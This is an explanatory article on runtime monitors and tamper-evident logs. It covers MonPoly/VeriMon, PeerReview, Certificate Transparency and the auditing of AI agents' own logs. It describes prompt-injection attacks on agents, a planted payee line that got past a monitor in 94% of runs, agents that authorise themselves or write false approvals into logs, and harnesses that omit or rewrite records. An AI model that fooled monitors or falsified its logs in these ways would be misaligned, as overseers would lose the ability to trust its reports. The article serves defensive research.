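Klaedtke points out in *Monitoring Security Policies* that monitoring is easier than enforcement, since a monitor only needs to observe events and can report violations late. Preventing a violation also requires some control over the system.

Fred Schneider proved in 2000 that a monitor whose only power is to stop a program can enforce only safety properties. At each step, such a monitor must decide whether to stop the program based on the events so far. To reject a run, it must stop the run after some prefix, and it will then also stop every other run that begins with that prefix. Every run it rejects therefore has a bad prefix, which makes the property it enforces a safety property.

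The converse does not hold. The 24-hour rule is a safety property, but stopping the agent at hour 28 would not send the missing flag or stop time from passing.

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later studied monitors that can also suppress and insert actions, which they called edit automata. Suppose the firm wants an email to leave only if its flag reaches the clerk, but the agent's software requests the email first and sends the flag second. A monitor that can only stop the program must either let the email go or stop the program before the software sends the flag. An edit automaton can hold the email back and release it only when the flag arrives. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved that this extra power lets a monitor enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

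Holding back an action works only while nothing else depends on it. An email to a supplier can usually wait an hour, but if the agent needs a web page to choose its next step, holding back the request stops the work.

In *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Hublet, Basin and Krstić study enforcers that can cause actions as well as suppress them. Such an enforcer could send the flag for email 3 itself shortly before hour 29. The 24-hour rule would then always hold as long as the clerk's queue worked, but the clerk might receive a great many flags.

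For AI agents, Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, sets out four conditions under which blocking prevents every unsafe effect:

- Every effect passes through a point where the software can hold it.
- Decisions and effects happen one at a time, so that the monitor judges each action against what has actually happened.
- The monitor rejects every action that would break the rule.
- A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, really does block the action.

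The first condition is complete mediation, and the last requires the system to fail closed. The second is easy to overlook. If two payments, each within a daily limit, arrive together and the monitor checks both before either goes through, their total can exceed the limit.

Ferrando also separates attempts from effects. If the rule is that the agent never requests an unapproved payment, one blocked request violates it permanently. A system that blocks requests whenever the rule is violated will refuse all later payments, including approved ones. Resetting the monitor after each refusal could erase approvals and revocations that later decisions depend on. His remedy is a gate that checks only whether the current request is allowed, given what has happened so far, and a separate audit monitor that records the failed attempt.

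### What the VeriMon proof covers

Frustrated by years of finding and fixing errors in MonPoly, Basin and colleagues built VeriMon. They defined the logic's meaning in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved that the monitor's output agrees with that meaning for the formulas VeriMon accepts. Isabelle then generated executable code from the verified algorithm. When they gave MonPoly and VeriMon the same random inputs, differences between the outputs exposed several more errors in MonPoly. The unverified tools remain in use because VeriMon is often slower.

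The proof does not cover the user interface or the MonPoly software that VeriMon uses to read formulas and log files. It also assumes that the formal definition of the logic expresses what its designers meant, and that the compiler and hardware work correctly.

Even with a perfect monitor, the firm needs an independent record. If run(3) is missing from the log, VeriMon correctly reports no violation. If flagged(2) is missing instead, it reports a violation that never happened. Somebody will probably investigate the false alarms caused by lost records of checks and flags, but lost records of actions hide gaps. Anyone who wants a clean report therefore has a reason to lose records of actions.

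One monitor in the family, POLIMON, can work with gaps, but only if it is notified that something is missing. It gives a formula the value "unknown" until the missing events arrive, and never has to retract a verdict.

Simplifying the trace can have the same effect as losing part of it. Ferrando proves that a monitor can give exact answers only if any two traces that look the same to it require the same answer. If the logging software removes the email's number from each approval, no algorithm can tell from the simplified trace which email was approved.

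### Monitors at Nokia, Google and the Internet Computer

In a study with Nokia, the MonPoly team audited the use of data from participants' mobile phones. The rules allowed only certain systems to receive the data, and required that it be anonymised before sharing and that data marked for deletion be removed from every system that held it. The main difficulty was determining the order of events, because each system kept its own log and, even with synchronised clocks, the logs did not show which of two events with the same time stamp came first. Checking every possible order quickly becomes impractical, so the team wrote the rules in a restricted form that gives the same answer whatever the order, and merged all events that shared a time stamp.

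If the firm merged its logs in this way but kept its own formula, ONCE would accept any check with the same time stamp as the email. If time stamps were in whole seconds, an email sent half a second before its check could pass.

A study with Google showed that the method scales. The team checked 26 billion log events, collected from about 35,000 computers over two years, against rules about access to sensitive resources, such as time limits on login tokens. For each rule, 1,000 computers split the log into 10,000 slices and ran MonPoly on them, which took 2 to 12 hours. Each slice has to contain every event that could affect its part of the answer. The firm could slice its log by email, so that each email's check, dispatch and flag stay together.

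The Internet Computer is a network of more than 1,200 machines that runs financial and other applications without a central owner. The team wrote rules for its consensus protocol, which the machines use to agree on results, and for common symptoms of past incidents. One rule compares how many messages each machine logs in ten minutes with the typical number for its group, and reports a machine whose count is more than 10% above or below the recent range. Because the rule counts a silent machine as having logged zero messages, it can detect a machine that has stopped reporting, which the firm's rule cannot do for an agent.

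The Internet Computer's logs needed considerable translation before MonPoly could use them. The team also learned that engineers wanted precise details of each violation to find its cause. The retrospective gives no violation counts for Nokia or the Internet Computer, so these deployments are good evidence that people can write such rules for real systems, but weaker evidence about how many problems the monitors catch.

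### Recorded attacks on AI agents

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on recorded runs of AI agents from three collections. The first, AgentDojo, is a benchmark in which emails and other content contain planted instructions meant to hijack an agent that uses tools for banking, travel, Slack and office work. The second, STAC, contains 483 attacks, each made of tool calls that look harmless one at a time. The third, R-Judge, contains 571 records that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

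The researchers wrote five rules, each requiring approval before one class of risky action: destroying data, switching off protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices. The experiment used recorded tool calls, with no agent running. A program translated the calls into events by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in the tool names, and a monitor then applied the rules. For AgentDojo, the main results come from recorded runs of the language model GPT-4o.

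| Recorded runs | Rule | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | All five | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | No harmless runs in the set |
| AgentDojo | All five | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| R-Judge | All five | 71 of 301 unsafe records (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |
| AgentDojo, banking only | Transfers need approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| AgentDojo, banking only | Transfers need a known payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |

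On STAC, the researchers' own monitor, MonPoly, VeriMon and the independently developed DejaVu all flagged the same 347 attacks, so the algorithms evidently did not cause the 136 misses. Kekatos and colleagues attribute the misses to attacks that end in an action outside the five classes, such as editing a calendar entry or a spam rule. Those actions were out of scope in the terms used here.

The monitor also applied the rule correctly when it flagged harmless runs. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so every risky action breaks the rule, and a simple list of risky words would give the same verdicts. AgentDojo gives the agent one user message at the start and no chance to ask for permission later. In τ-bench, a benchmark whose instructions tell the agent to ask before making changes, the user gives permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. Whether an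 approval monitor is useful therefore depends heavily on whether the system gives anyone a chance to approve.

The rule about known payees makes better use of the trace by flagging a transfer only if the recipient has not appeared before as a sender or recipient in the account data. The fall from 44% to 24% is based on only 25 harmless banking runs, but when the researchers repeated the comparison on 700 harmless runs of various models, the new rule removed 75 alarms and added none.

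It was also easy to fool. The researchers added one line to the text the agent had read, formatted like an account entry and naming the attacker as a payee. The monitor then accepted 94% of the 403 banking runs with successful attacks that it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule so that a payee counted as known only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made. The planted line no longer worked in any run, and the rule caught as many attacks as before without flagging more harmless runs. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still get past the rule.

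Translation errors can make the monitor miss violations even when no attacker causes them. The word list for approvals originally included "ack", which also matched unrelated Slack tools, so the monitor counted some ordinary calls as approvals. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. In one STAC attack, the agent called a tool named confirm_for_deletion before deleting data. The translation counted the agent's own call as an approval, so the monitor raised no alert.

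None of the three collections records the time of events, so nobody could test a 24-hour rule on them. The researchers wrote their own short log to test a rule that allows a data export only if someone consented in the previous 24 hours. The log recorded consent at hour 0, and MonPoly accepted an export at hour 12 but rejected one at hour 48. After new consent at hour 50, it accepted an export at hour 60. This test shows that the logic can express the rule, but it doesn't measure how often agents would break it.

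### Eighteen simulated missions

In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) compared MonPoly with their own monitor on simulated medical evacuations. An agent plans flights and shares casualty records under rules about the order and timing of its actions. For example, a flight for an urgent casualty must start within an hour of the report, and the agent may share a record with a partner only after somebody has authorised that release.

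The test used nine traces with an attack and nine without, which together gave 32 time points. The team's monitor and MonPoly found violations at the same six time points. DejaVu found five, because the version the team used cannot express time limits and so could not detect the late flight.

The two monitors' agreement at all 32 points is good evidence that the team implemented these rules as the logic defines them. The evidence is weaker for two of the six formulas tested, which were never violated because no trace omitted the clearance or launch authority they require. The comparison also could not reveal events missing from the traces, because both monitors used the same record of each mission.

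Other tests by the same team did reveal gaps. Three tools could place a casualty record without going through the location check, so an agent could copy a record straight to a forbidden partner without breaking any rule that the monitor evaluated. The researchers found each gap by a different accident. They then wrote a test that tries every tool that can place a record and requires a refusal when the destination is forbidden. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that completeness depends on which tools the agent has as well as on the rules.

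The agent could also authorise itself to release a record and then release it, which satisfied the rule on authorisation. The team fixed this by recording who issued each authorisation and accepting only those from someone other than the agent. The firm needs the same precaution, or its agent could satisfy the formula by writing checked(3) into the log.

### Which rules needed a trained model to read text

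Neither study used a trained model to turn text into logical facts. The rules about approvals, payees, deadlines and locations could work from structured data, such as tool names, account numbers and time stamps. But in roughly 29% of the STAC cases, the harm comes from the content of a text or from the agent's trust in a tool's output. The rules could flag those cases only by flagging the act of sending. The low detection rate on R-Judge has the same cause, since many of its unsafe records involve bad advice, misinformation or breaches of privacy.

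The evacuation rules did depend on the meaning of text in three places. The monitor had to determine whether an unmarked record identified a casualty, whether a supposedly anonymous summary still identified one, and whether the description of a medical flight's cargo mentioned ammunition. The team used a fixed list of words for these checks and acknowledge that an attacker could get around it by paraphrasing. They propose replacing the list with a trained classifier that has a known error rate and can decline to answer, but they have not built one.

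Their design allows for such uncertainty by treating a match in the text as only a presumed violation, which the system can either refuse or pass to a human operator. When the system refused presumed violations, none of the nine attacks succeeded. When it passed them on, the team counted one attack in nine as successful because the system had not blocked it. Under the firm's rule, that action would count as flagged, and the outcome would depend on the operator.

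*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) suggests that language models could also help to write the rules by drafting formulas from ordinary language, but argues that building monitors and enforcing their verdicts must remain formal. Drafts need careful review. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. That language differs from MonPoly's, and newer models may do better, but a mistranslated rule is hard to detect afterwards because the monitor will enforce it as written.

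A classifier that supplies facts to the monitor affects completeness most when it decides which actions the rule covers. Suppose the firm's rule applies only to emails that mention prices, and a classifier recognises 95% of them. The other 5% never appear as run(a) in the trace, so VeriMon reports no violations even if nobody checks or flags those emails, and its report is correct for the trace it received.

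## Logs that expose omissions: PeerReview and Certificate Transparency

A monitor such as VeriMon can check only the events in its log, and that log usually comes from the system under audit, which could leave events out. Two designs address this problem for parties that don't trust each other. In PeerReview, computers exchange signed receipts for every message, so each holds evidence of what the other sent and received. Certificate Transparency covers the certificates that identify websites, and relies on browsers to refuse any that arrive without receipts from public logs.

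### Receipts for every message

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for networks whose computers, or nodes, belong to different organisations. Any node may be faulty, hacked or run by somebody with a reason to cheat. Each node logs the messages it sends and receives, and links the entries in a hash chain.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same value. For entry number k, PeerReview computes

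hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ))

where sₖ is the entry's sequence number, tₖ its type (such as "sent" or "received"), cₖ its content, and ‖ means joining pieces of data end to end. Because each hash depends on the one before, changing entry 5 changes every hash from entry 5 onwards. The log's owner could simply recompute them all, so the chain alone proves little. The node therefore also signs its latest sequence number and hash and gives them to another node. With this signed statement, called an authenticator, in someone else's hands, the owner can't alter earlier entries without contradicting its own signature.

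Suppose the firm with the invoice-paying agent and its bank both ran PeerReview. A payment order would go through three steps:

1. The firm's node logs the order as sent and attaches an authenticator for that entry.
2. The bank's node checks the signature, logs the order as received, and returns an acknowledgement with an authenticator of its own.
3. If no valid acknowledgement arrives, the firm's node sends a challenge to a group of other nodes, the bank's witnesses, which demand one.

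The firm can no longer drop the order from its log, because the bank holds a signed hash that the shortened log can't reproduce. The bank can't deny receiving an order it acknowledged. It also can't invent an order, because every entry for a received message must contain the sender's authenticator.

### Witnesses and replay

The firm could still keep two logs, each a valid chain, and show the bank the one with the order and the auditors the one without it. The bank's node therefore forwards the firm's authenticators to the firm's witnesses. Each witness regularly picks the authenticators with the lowest and highest sequence numbers and demands all the entries in between. Those entries form one chain containing the hashes in all the other authenticators if the firm has kept a single log, but not if it has kept two. The bank might collude with the firm and withhold the authenticators, so the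 bank's witnesses also extract them from the bank's log and pass them on.

The witnesses then check the node's behaviour by replaying its log. A witness starts a reference copy of the node's software from a recorded state, feeds it the logged inputs and compares its outputs with the logged ones. A mismatch proves a fault, and any other node can repeat the test. The software itself serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a formal one.

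Silence is harder to judge, since a node that doesn't answer may just have a slow connection. PeerReview marks such a node as suspected until it responds, and other nodes can refuse to deal with it in the meantime. In a test on a network that streamed content from node to node, one node forwarded data only when its witnesses challenged it, and it sent more traffic than a cooperative node.

### What PeerReview guarantees

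Haeberlen and colleagues prove two properties, completeness and accuracy, each in two parts. Their definitions rely on observable messages, which are messages that affect a correct node directly or through a chain of other messages. A node is *detectably faulty* if it sends an observable message and the history behind that message either breaks the protocol or contradicts the history behind another of its observable messages. A node is *detectably ignorant* if it is not detectably faulty but a correct node sent it a message and none of its observable messages reflects the receipt of that message. Exposing a node means holding proof of its misbehaviour.

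**Completeness** means that (1) every correct node eventually suspects every detectably ignorant node forever, and (2) if a node is detectably faulty with respect to a message, every correct node eventually exposes or forever suspects either that node or one of its faulty accomplices. Accomplices are faulty nodes that the offending messages affected.

**Accuracy.** (1) No correct node suspects another correct node forever. (2) No correct node ever exposes another correct node.

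The second part of completeness may identify only an accomplice of the faulty node, and it promises detection "eventually", with no deadline. In practice, the delay depends largely on the interval between audits. In one experiment with audits every ten seconds, three nodes in an email network denied that a stored object existed, and the system exposed them after their first false reply.

The proofs assume that messages between correct nodes eventually arrive, that nobody can forge signatures, and that every node is either correct itself or has at least one correct witness. The last condition is expensive. If a tenth of 10,000 nodes may be faulty, each node needs 1,000 witnesses to be certain of a correct one. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that the email network could meet the full guarantee with only about 130 nodes on home broadband. They also offer a cheaper version. With N nodes,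 a faulty fraction φ and ψ witnesses per node, the chance that some node has only faulty witnesses is at most

1 − (1 − φ^ψ)^N

For 10,000 nodes and φ = 0.1, ten witnesses reduce this to one in a million. With a similar reduction in the exchange of authenticators, the email network could grow beyond 10,000 nodes. The system might then miss a fault, but it would still never expose a correct node.

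Some omissions can't be detected by any amount of checking. If two faulty nodes exchange a message, leave it out of both logs and behave normally towards everyone else, no correct node has any evidence of the message. PeerReview also can't verify whether a node's reports about the outside world are true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale.

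### Software whose outputs vary

The proof that no correct node gets exposed depends on determinism, meaning that the same starting state and inputs always produce the same outputs. A correct node logs its inputs and outputs faithfully, so a deterministic replay must match the log. Without determinism, the replay could differ from the log even though the node was correct, and the witness would then have false evidence of misbehavior.

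Ordinary software varies too, but programmers can often remove or record the causes. PeerReview stored the seeds of random-number generators, logged the time of each event and, for a file server, changed 467 lines of the operating system. An operator could in principle do the same for a language model that picks its words partly at random, by fixing the model version, the random seed and every other detail of the computation that can affect the result. A firm that rents a model over the internet usually controls few of these.

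PeerReview lets designers leave a component out of the replay and log its output as an input to the rest of the system. The firm could do this with the language model that checks its emails. A witness could then prove that the software held back every email logged as rejected, but not that the model gave the logged verdicts. The firm's node could make up an "accepted" verdict, just as the weather station could make up the wind speed. If another organisation ran the model and signed each verdict, the firm could no longer invent one, although the verdict might still be wrong.

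Replay offers more than completeness of reporting needs, which is only that each action was checked or flagged. A second run of the model need not reach the same verdict. Haeberlen and colleagues treat the secure log and the replay as separate parts, and suggest that auditors could test the log against a formal specification instead of replaying it. A monitor like MonPoly could run that test.

### Merkle trees with four certificates

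In PeerReview, the party that receives a message holds the evidence, but the victim of a bad website certificate takes no part in creating it. A certificate is a signed statement from a company, called a certificate authority, that ties a website's name to a cryptographic key. Browsers recognise many authorities, and if one makes a mistake or gets hacked, it can issue a certificate that lets a stranger impersonate a bank's website. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, writes that such certificates usually went unnoticed before Certificate Transparency. Under that system, authorities submit certificates to public logs, where website owners can look for any they didn't request. Issuing a certificate is the in-scope action, and the log entry is the flag.

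A log can contain more than a billion certificates, and checking a plain hash chain of that length would take far too long. The logs therefore use Merkle trees, which combine hashes in pairs. For four certificates, C₁ to C₄, the tree is:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Leaves | a = H(C₁), b = H(C₂), c = H(C₃), d = H(C₄) |
| Middle | e = H(a ‖ b), f = H(c ‖ d) |
| Root | r₄ = H(e ‖ f) |

The log's operator periodically signs the number of entries together with the root. This signed tree head commits the operator to the log's entire contents.

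An *inclusion proof* shows that a certificate is in the tree. The proof for C₃ is two hashes, d and e. The reader hashes C₃ to get c, computes f = H(c ‖ d) and then H(e ‖ f), and compares the result with the signed root. The number of hashes grows only with the height of the tree. A proof for a log with 1.25 billion entries needs at most 31 hashes, less than a kilobyte in total.

A *consistency proof* shows that the operator has only added entries. When the log held three certificates, its root was r₃ = H(e ‖ c). The proof that the four-entry tree extends the three-entry tree consists of c, d and e. The reader checks that H(e ‖ c) equals the old root and that H(e ‖ H(c ‖ d)) equals the new one. If the operator had replaced C₂ in the meantime, e would have changed, and no single value of e would fit both roots.

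A mismatched root shows that a log has changed, but not whether the change was deliberate. In June 2021, Ayer's monitoring software downloaded 65,569,149 entries from a log called Yeti 2022 and calculated a root that differed from the signed one. He traced the difference to a single wrong bit in the hash of one entry, probably caused by a hardware error or a cosmic ray. The operator had already signed the root and couldn't repair the log, so it stopped taking new entries and browsers prepared to drop it.

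### Promises to log and split views

Logs in the older format may return a receipt, called a signed certificate timestamp, before they add the certificate to the tree. The receipt is the operator's promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, the maximum merge delay. Chromium's *Recognized Logs* lists this as 24 hours for Google's Argon 2024 log. Anyone who has seen a receipt can later demand an inclusion proof. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a late draft of the standard's second version, describes a log's failure to supply one as evidence that the log is not working correctly.

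During those 24 hours, an attacker could use a certificate that nobody can yet find in the log. A newer design, Sunlight, prevents this. *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* explains that the log collects requests, adds them to the tree once a second, and only then issues receipts. The wait for a receipt averages about 0.7 seconds.

A dishonest operator could also keep two trees, showing the victim's browser one that contains the forged certificate and the website's owner one that doesn't. This split view is the same trick as keeping two logs in PeerReview. Every inclusion and consistency proof would succeed within its own tree. Two signed tree heads with the same size but different roots would expose the operator if someone obtained both.

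PeerReview assigns witnesses to check its logs. For certificates, independent monitors and browser makers do most of the checking. Acer (2025), in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, describes software at Google that checks whether logs include certificates on time and whether their trees are consistent. Google also audits receipts from certificates that people encounter while browsing. Hardenize explains that these audits can uncover fraudulent certificates in use.

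People still disagree about what proves that a log broke its promise. Ayer (2026), in *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature*, reported log entries whose timestamps implied that the operator had added them too late. The operator replied that it had never returned receipts for them, and Chrome's deadline applies only to certificates with receipts. Ayer argued that the operator's signature on a tree containing those timestamps should be enough proof. Otherwise, an operator could backdate receipts to help an authority that Chrome no longer trusts, and outsiders would probably never obtain the receipts to prove it. Philippe Boneff agreed that the timestamps were suspicious but doubted that a signed tree head proves when the log received an entry.

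### Why authorities report at all

Merkle trees can reveal that an operator removed a certificate from a log, but not that an authority never submitted one. The solution is to make certificates useless unless they are logged. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling aim for browsers and other clients to eventually refuse certificates that don't appear in a log, "effectively forcing" authorities to submit them all.

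Chrome now does this with receipts. Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate with embedded receipts needs them from two different logs if it is valid for up to 180 days, and from three if longer. The logs must belong to at least two operators, and Chrome must still accept at least one of the logs at the time of the check. Otherwise, the certificate fails to validate. To embed the receipts, the authority first submits a precertificate with the same information, then adds the receipts to the final version. Apple has similar rules, and Wilson (2025), in *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*, announced changes to keep Mozilla in line with other browsers.

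An attacker who gets an unlogged certificate for the bank's website therefore can't use it against people with an up-to-date copy of Chrome, even if nobody notices that it is missing from the logs. If he has it logged, the bank can find it there.

This protection has limits. Chrome checks the signature on a receipt but doesn't demand an inclusion proof before it loads the page, so a certificate could stay hidden if two log operators both broke their promises to publish it. If Chrome hasn't received a new list of logs for 70 days, it stops requiring receipts, because an old list might cause it to reject certificates from new logs. Programs that never check receipts get no direct protection. And a forged certificate will go unnoticed in a public log unless the website's owner watches the logs.

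The strictness sometimes causes errors on honest websites. In an incident reported to Mozilla in December 2025, the certificate authority IdenTrust had used a log that some copies of Chrome did not yet recognise, and some customers saw an error message saying that certificate transparency was required.

Google has since added a direct duty to report. Since 15 June 2026, the *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required authorities to log every precertificate in at least one recognised log before they issue the certificate. Google only recommends logging the final certificate. The literal wording of the duty doesn't cover a certificate issued without a precertificate, but Chrome would reject that certificate if it had no receipts.

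Chrome accepts logs in two formats: the original one and static-ct-api, which publishes the tree as ordinary files and encourages logs to add an entry before giving a receipt. At first, Chrome required at least one receipt from a log in the original format, in case the new software failed. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping that condition in November 2025, and the current policy no longer lists it. Version 2.0 of the Certificate Transparency standard, meant to replace the original, remains experimental.

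### How DigiCert's logs missed their deadlines

In March 2025, three logs run by DigiCert, a certificate authority, missed their promised deadlines for adding new entries by several days. According to the company's own account, *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025), the databases behind the logs could not keep up with a surge of new entries. In one log, Nessie 2025, DigiCert also found entries in the database that had never reached the tree.

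Outsiders noticed the problem before DigiCert's engineers understood it. Google notified the company of missed deadlines on 17 March, and the next day the engineers reported no major problem. By 27 March, Google's audits of certificates in use were regularly producing reports about certificates that carried receipts from two of the logs. DigiCert's internal alarms had also gone off, but nobody acted on the ones for Nessie until 31 March. Blevins and his colleagues blamed alert fatigue, gaps in training and unclear responsibility. The company then gave up all three logs.

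The public evidence exposed the missing entries, even though nobody had acted on the company's internal flags. The missing entries did limited damage to websites because a retired log's earlier receipts still count towards the required number if another receipt comes from a log in good standing.

DigiCert handled the next problem better. When its Yeti 2025 log slowed down in April, the company stopped accepting new certificates so that it wouldn't miss more deadlines (Blevins et al., 2025, *DigiCert Yeti2025 issues*). Google's policy encourages operators to fail closed in this way, by refusing to sign promises that they may not keep. DigiCert reopened the log in May, but the log later had errors that nobody could repair, and Ibarra Lopez announced its retirement in July (2025, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*).

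### Making the report part of the action

Google plans to remove the remaining gap between issuing a certificate and logging it. It is developing Merkle Tree Certificates, which can't exist unless they are in the tree (DigiCert, 2026), mainly because quantum-resistant signatures would make today's certificates and receipts much larger. Google and the internet company Cloudflare are already testing the design on real traffic. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google intends to bring in existing log operators in early 2027 and settle the rules for more authorities in the third quarter of that year.

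PeerReview catches an omission because a second party saw the event, while Certificate Transparency makes an action's effect depend on reporting it. The firm could use both approaches for payments. The bank sees every order, so its signed acknowledgements would expose a payment missing from the agent's log. The firm could also ask the bank to carry out only orders with a signed receipt from the checking program or the clerk's queue, so an unreported order would move no money. The firm's mail server could require the same kind of receipt before sending an email. Neither approach would help if the agent copied a customer list into its own notes, because no second party sees the copy or has to accept it.

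## What an AI agent's own log can and cannot prove

In most AI agents, only the harness writes the log. The harness is the software that passes messages between the language model and its tools, and it also carries out the actions it records. PeerReview and Certificate Transparency rely on a second party to expose omissions, but most agents' logs have none. The main result of *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) is that an auditor cannot establish from such a log that every action followed a rule, however well cryptography protects its entries.

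### Stating a claim so that records can settle it

No record could settle a claim as vague as "our agent is safe". Zhao calls a claim auditable when somebody has specified four things before reading any records:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
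- the rule for reaching a verdict

The definition is adapted from a practice of professional auditors. Before accepting an engagement, auditors check whether suitable criteria exist and whether they can get the evidence.

A claim that every in-scope action meets a policy can receive one of three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one in-scope action broke the policy. If the breach is that something is missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the period. The claim is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every in-scope action, and each action conforms. Otherwise the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

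A claim of complete reporting fits this form. The firm with the invoice-paying agent could claim that every payment and external email in March was checked or reached the clerk, and name two records that the agent doesn't write, the bank's statement and the mail server's log.

The "undecidable" verdict comes from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which judged single actions. The paper proved that if a policy depends on information missing from all the relevant entries, the log is not enough to determine whether the agent complied, however many events it contains. For example, a log of a million payments without account numbers can't show whether the money went to approved accounts.

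### An email agent in five states of evidence

Zhao illustrates the method with invented records. A firm's agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm claims that "a person approves every external email". That claim specifies no policy, period or records, so Zhao narrows it to the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires a grant, a permission issued by a separate authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the email left. The agent writes its own log, the authorization server logs the grants, and a mail gateway logs the deliveries.

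In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. The configuration allows emails to any domain and includes an approval step, but it contains no record of any email, so the auditor can't determine whether the claim about March is true.

State B adds the logs for one email, tx-19. The server recorded a user's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded delivery to the same recipient four seconds later, with a matching attachment. This email met the policy, but proving the claim still requires a match for every other delivery in March.

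In state C, the auditor finds tx-23, an email sent to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat interface under the user's account. But the authorization server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant for this email, and this contradicts the claim of approval. The user may well have meant to send it, but the only evidence of approval comes from the agent's own software, and the policy doesn't accept such evidence.

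State D concerns tx-31. The agent's log lists no grant, and the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. Perhaps nobody approved the email, or the record of its approval was lost with the log. The verdict is therefore undecidable, but losing the log is itself a fault.

In state E, the agent's log has valid signatures and an intact hash chain, but it lists three external emails with attachments, while the gateway's log lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its harness doesn't log, the harness may have dropped the entry, or a person may have sent it from the same account. No grant covers the fourth email, so the agent broke the policy if it sent that email, but the records don't show who sent it. Zhao recommends that the gateway record which program sent each message.

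### Two histories with the same records

Zhao's model makes the reasoning behind these verdicts precise. In it, the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may omit actions but never invents them. Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter their records. A *world* is one possible history of the period, including its records. An auditor's rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

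Let R(w) be the records that the rule uses in world w. The central lemma is:

*if R(w₁) = R(w₂), and the claim is true in w₁ but false in w₂, then a sound rule returns "undecidable" in both worlds*

The rule uses only the records, which are the same in both worlds, so it must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in w₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁, so the rule must return "undecidable".

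Suppose the agent's log lists two emails, a and b, both sent with valid grants. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third, c, without a grant and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the log alone which one happened.

The corollary on coverage generalises the example. Suppose that in every world the agent could have committed one more violation without changing any independent record the auditor reads. Then a sound rule never returns "supported". If the claim is false, that verdict would be wrong. If the claim is true, there is another world in which the agent commits one extra violation and leaves it out of its log. The auditor reads the same log and independent records in both worlds, but the claim is false in the second, so by the lemma the verdict must be "undecidable".

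The corollary on authorization applies when a policy requires a person to approve each action together with the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient and the attachment. Suppose the independent records lack such an approval for even one action, perhaps because only the harness recorded it. Then there is a twin world in which the same email went out and the harness logged the same confirmation, but nobody approved anything. This is possible because the model rules out invented actions but not invented approvals. An independent record that omits the recipient is also insufficient, because the person might have approved sending the document to somebody else. Zhao notes that a draft internet standard for agents' identities requires tamper-evident audit records, but its minimum fields don't include details such as the recipient.

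The corollary on integrity and completeness follows from the corollary on coverage. Leaving out an action doesn't change the entries that the agent does submit, so their signatures remain valid and their hashes match, even if an outsider holds a copy of the latest hash. These protections can show that nobody changed the entries later, but they can't justify the label "supported". *Auditable Agents* grades log integrity on a scale from no protection to digital signatures, and a log could reach the top grade with half of the agent's actions missing.

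Refuting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the records show an in-scope email that no grant in the complete log covers, the claim is false, whatever happened to the other emails. Similarly, one payment that the agent made without a check or a flag refutes the invoice firm's claim of complete reporting. To support that claim, the firm needs independent records that would have revealed any unreported payment or email, which in practice means a record of every payment and email.

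Refutation still has requirements. The email claim could be contradicted only because one record, the log of grants, was complete. The argument also depends on the harness never logging an action that didn't happen. Without that assumption, it might be as unclear who sent tx-23 as who sent the fourth email. The corollaries don't need the assumption, because allowing invented entries only adds possible worlds.

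All three conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The agent's and gateway's logs could match entry for entry even if the agent sent other emails through a webmail account that bypasses the gateway. An auditor would also need evidence of complete mediation, meaning that no action can bypass the gateway.

### Records that a harness falsified

Zhao's case contains no measurements, but *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-source coding harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. Each harness ran every task twice with Claude Sonnet 5 and twice with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Three of the harnesses then ran every task twice with GPT-5.5, for a total of 364 runs.

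The researchers kept a second record, called the ledger, outside the harness. It contained every request to the model, every reply, every program started and every file changed. They compared the two records to find messages the harness had omitted, which appear only in the ledger, and messages it had invented or rewritten, which appear only in the harness's record.

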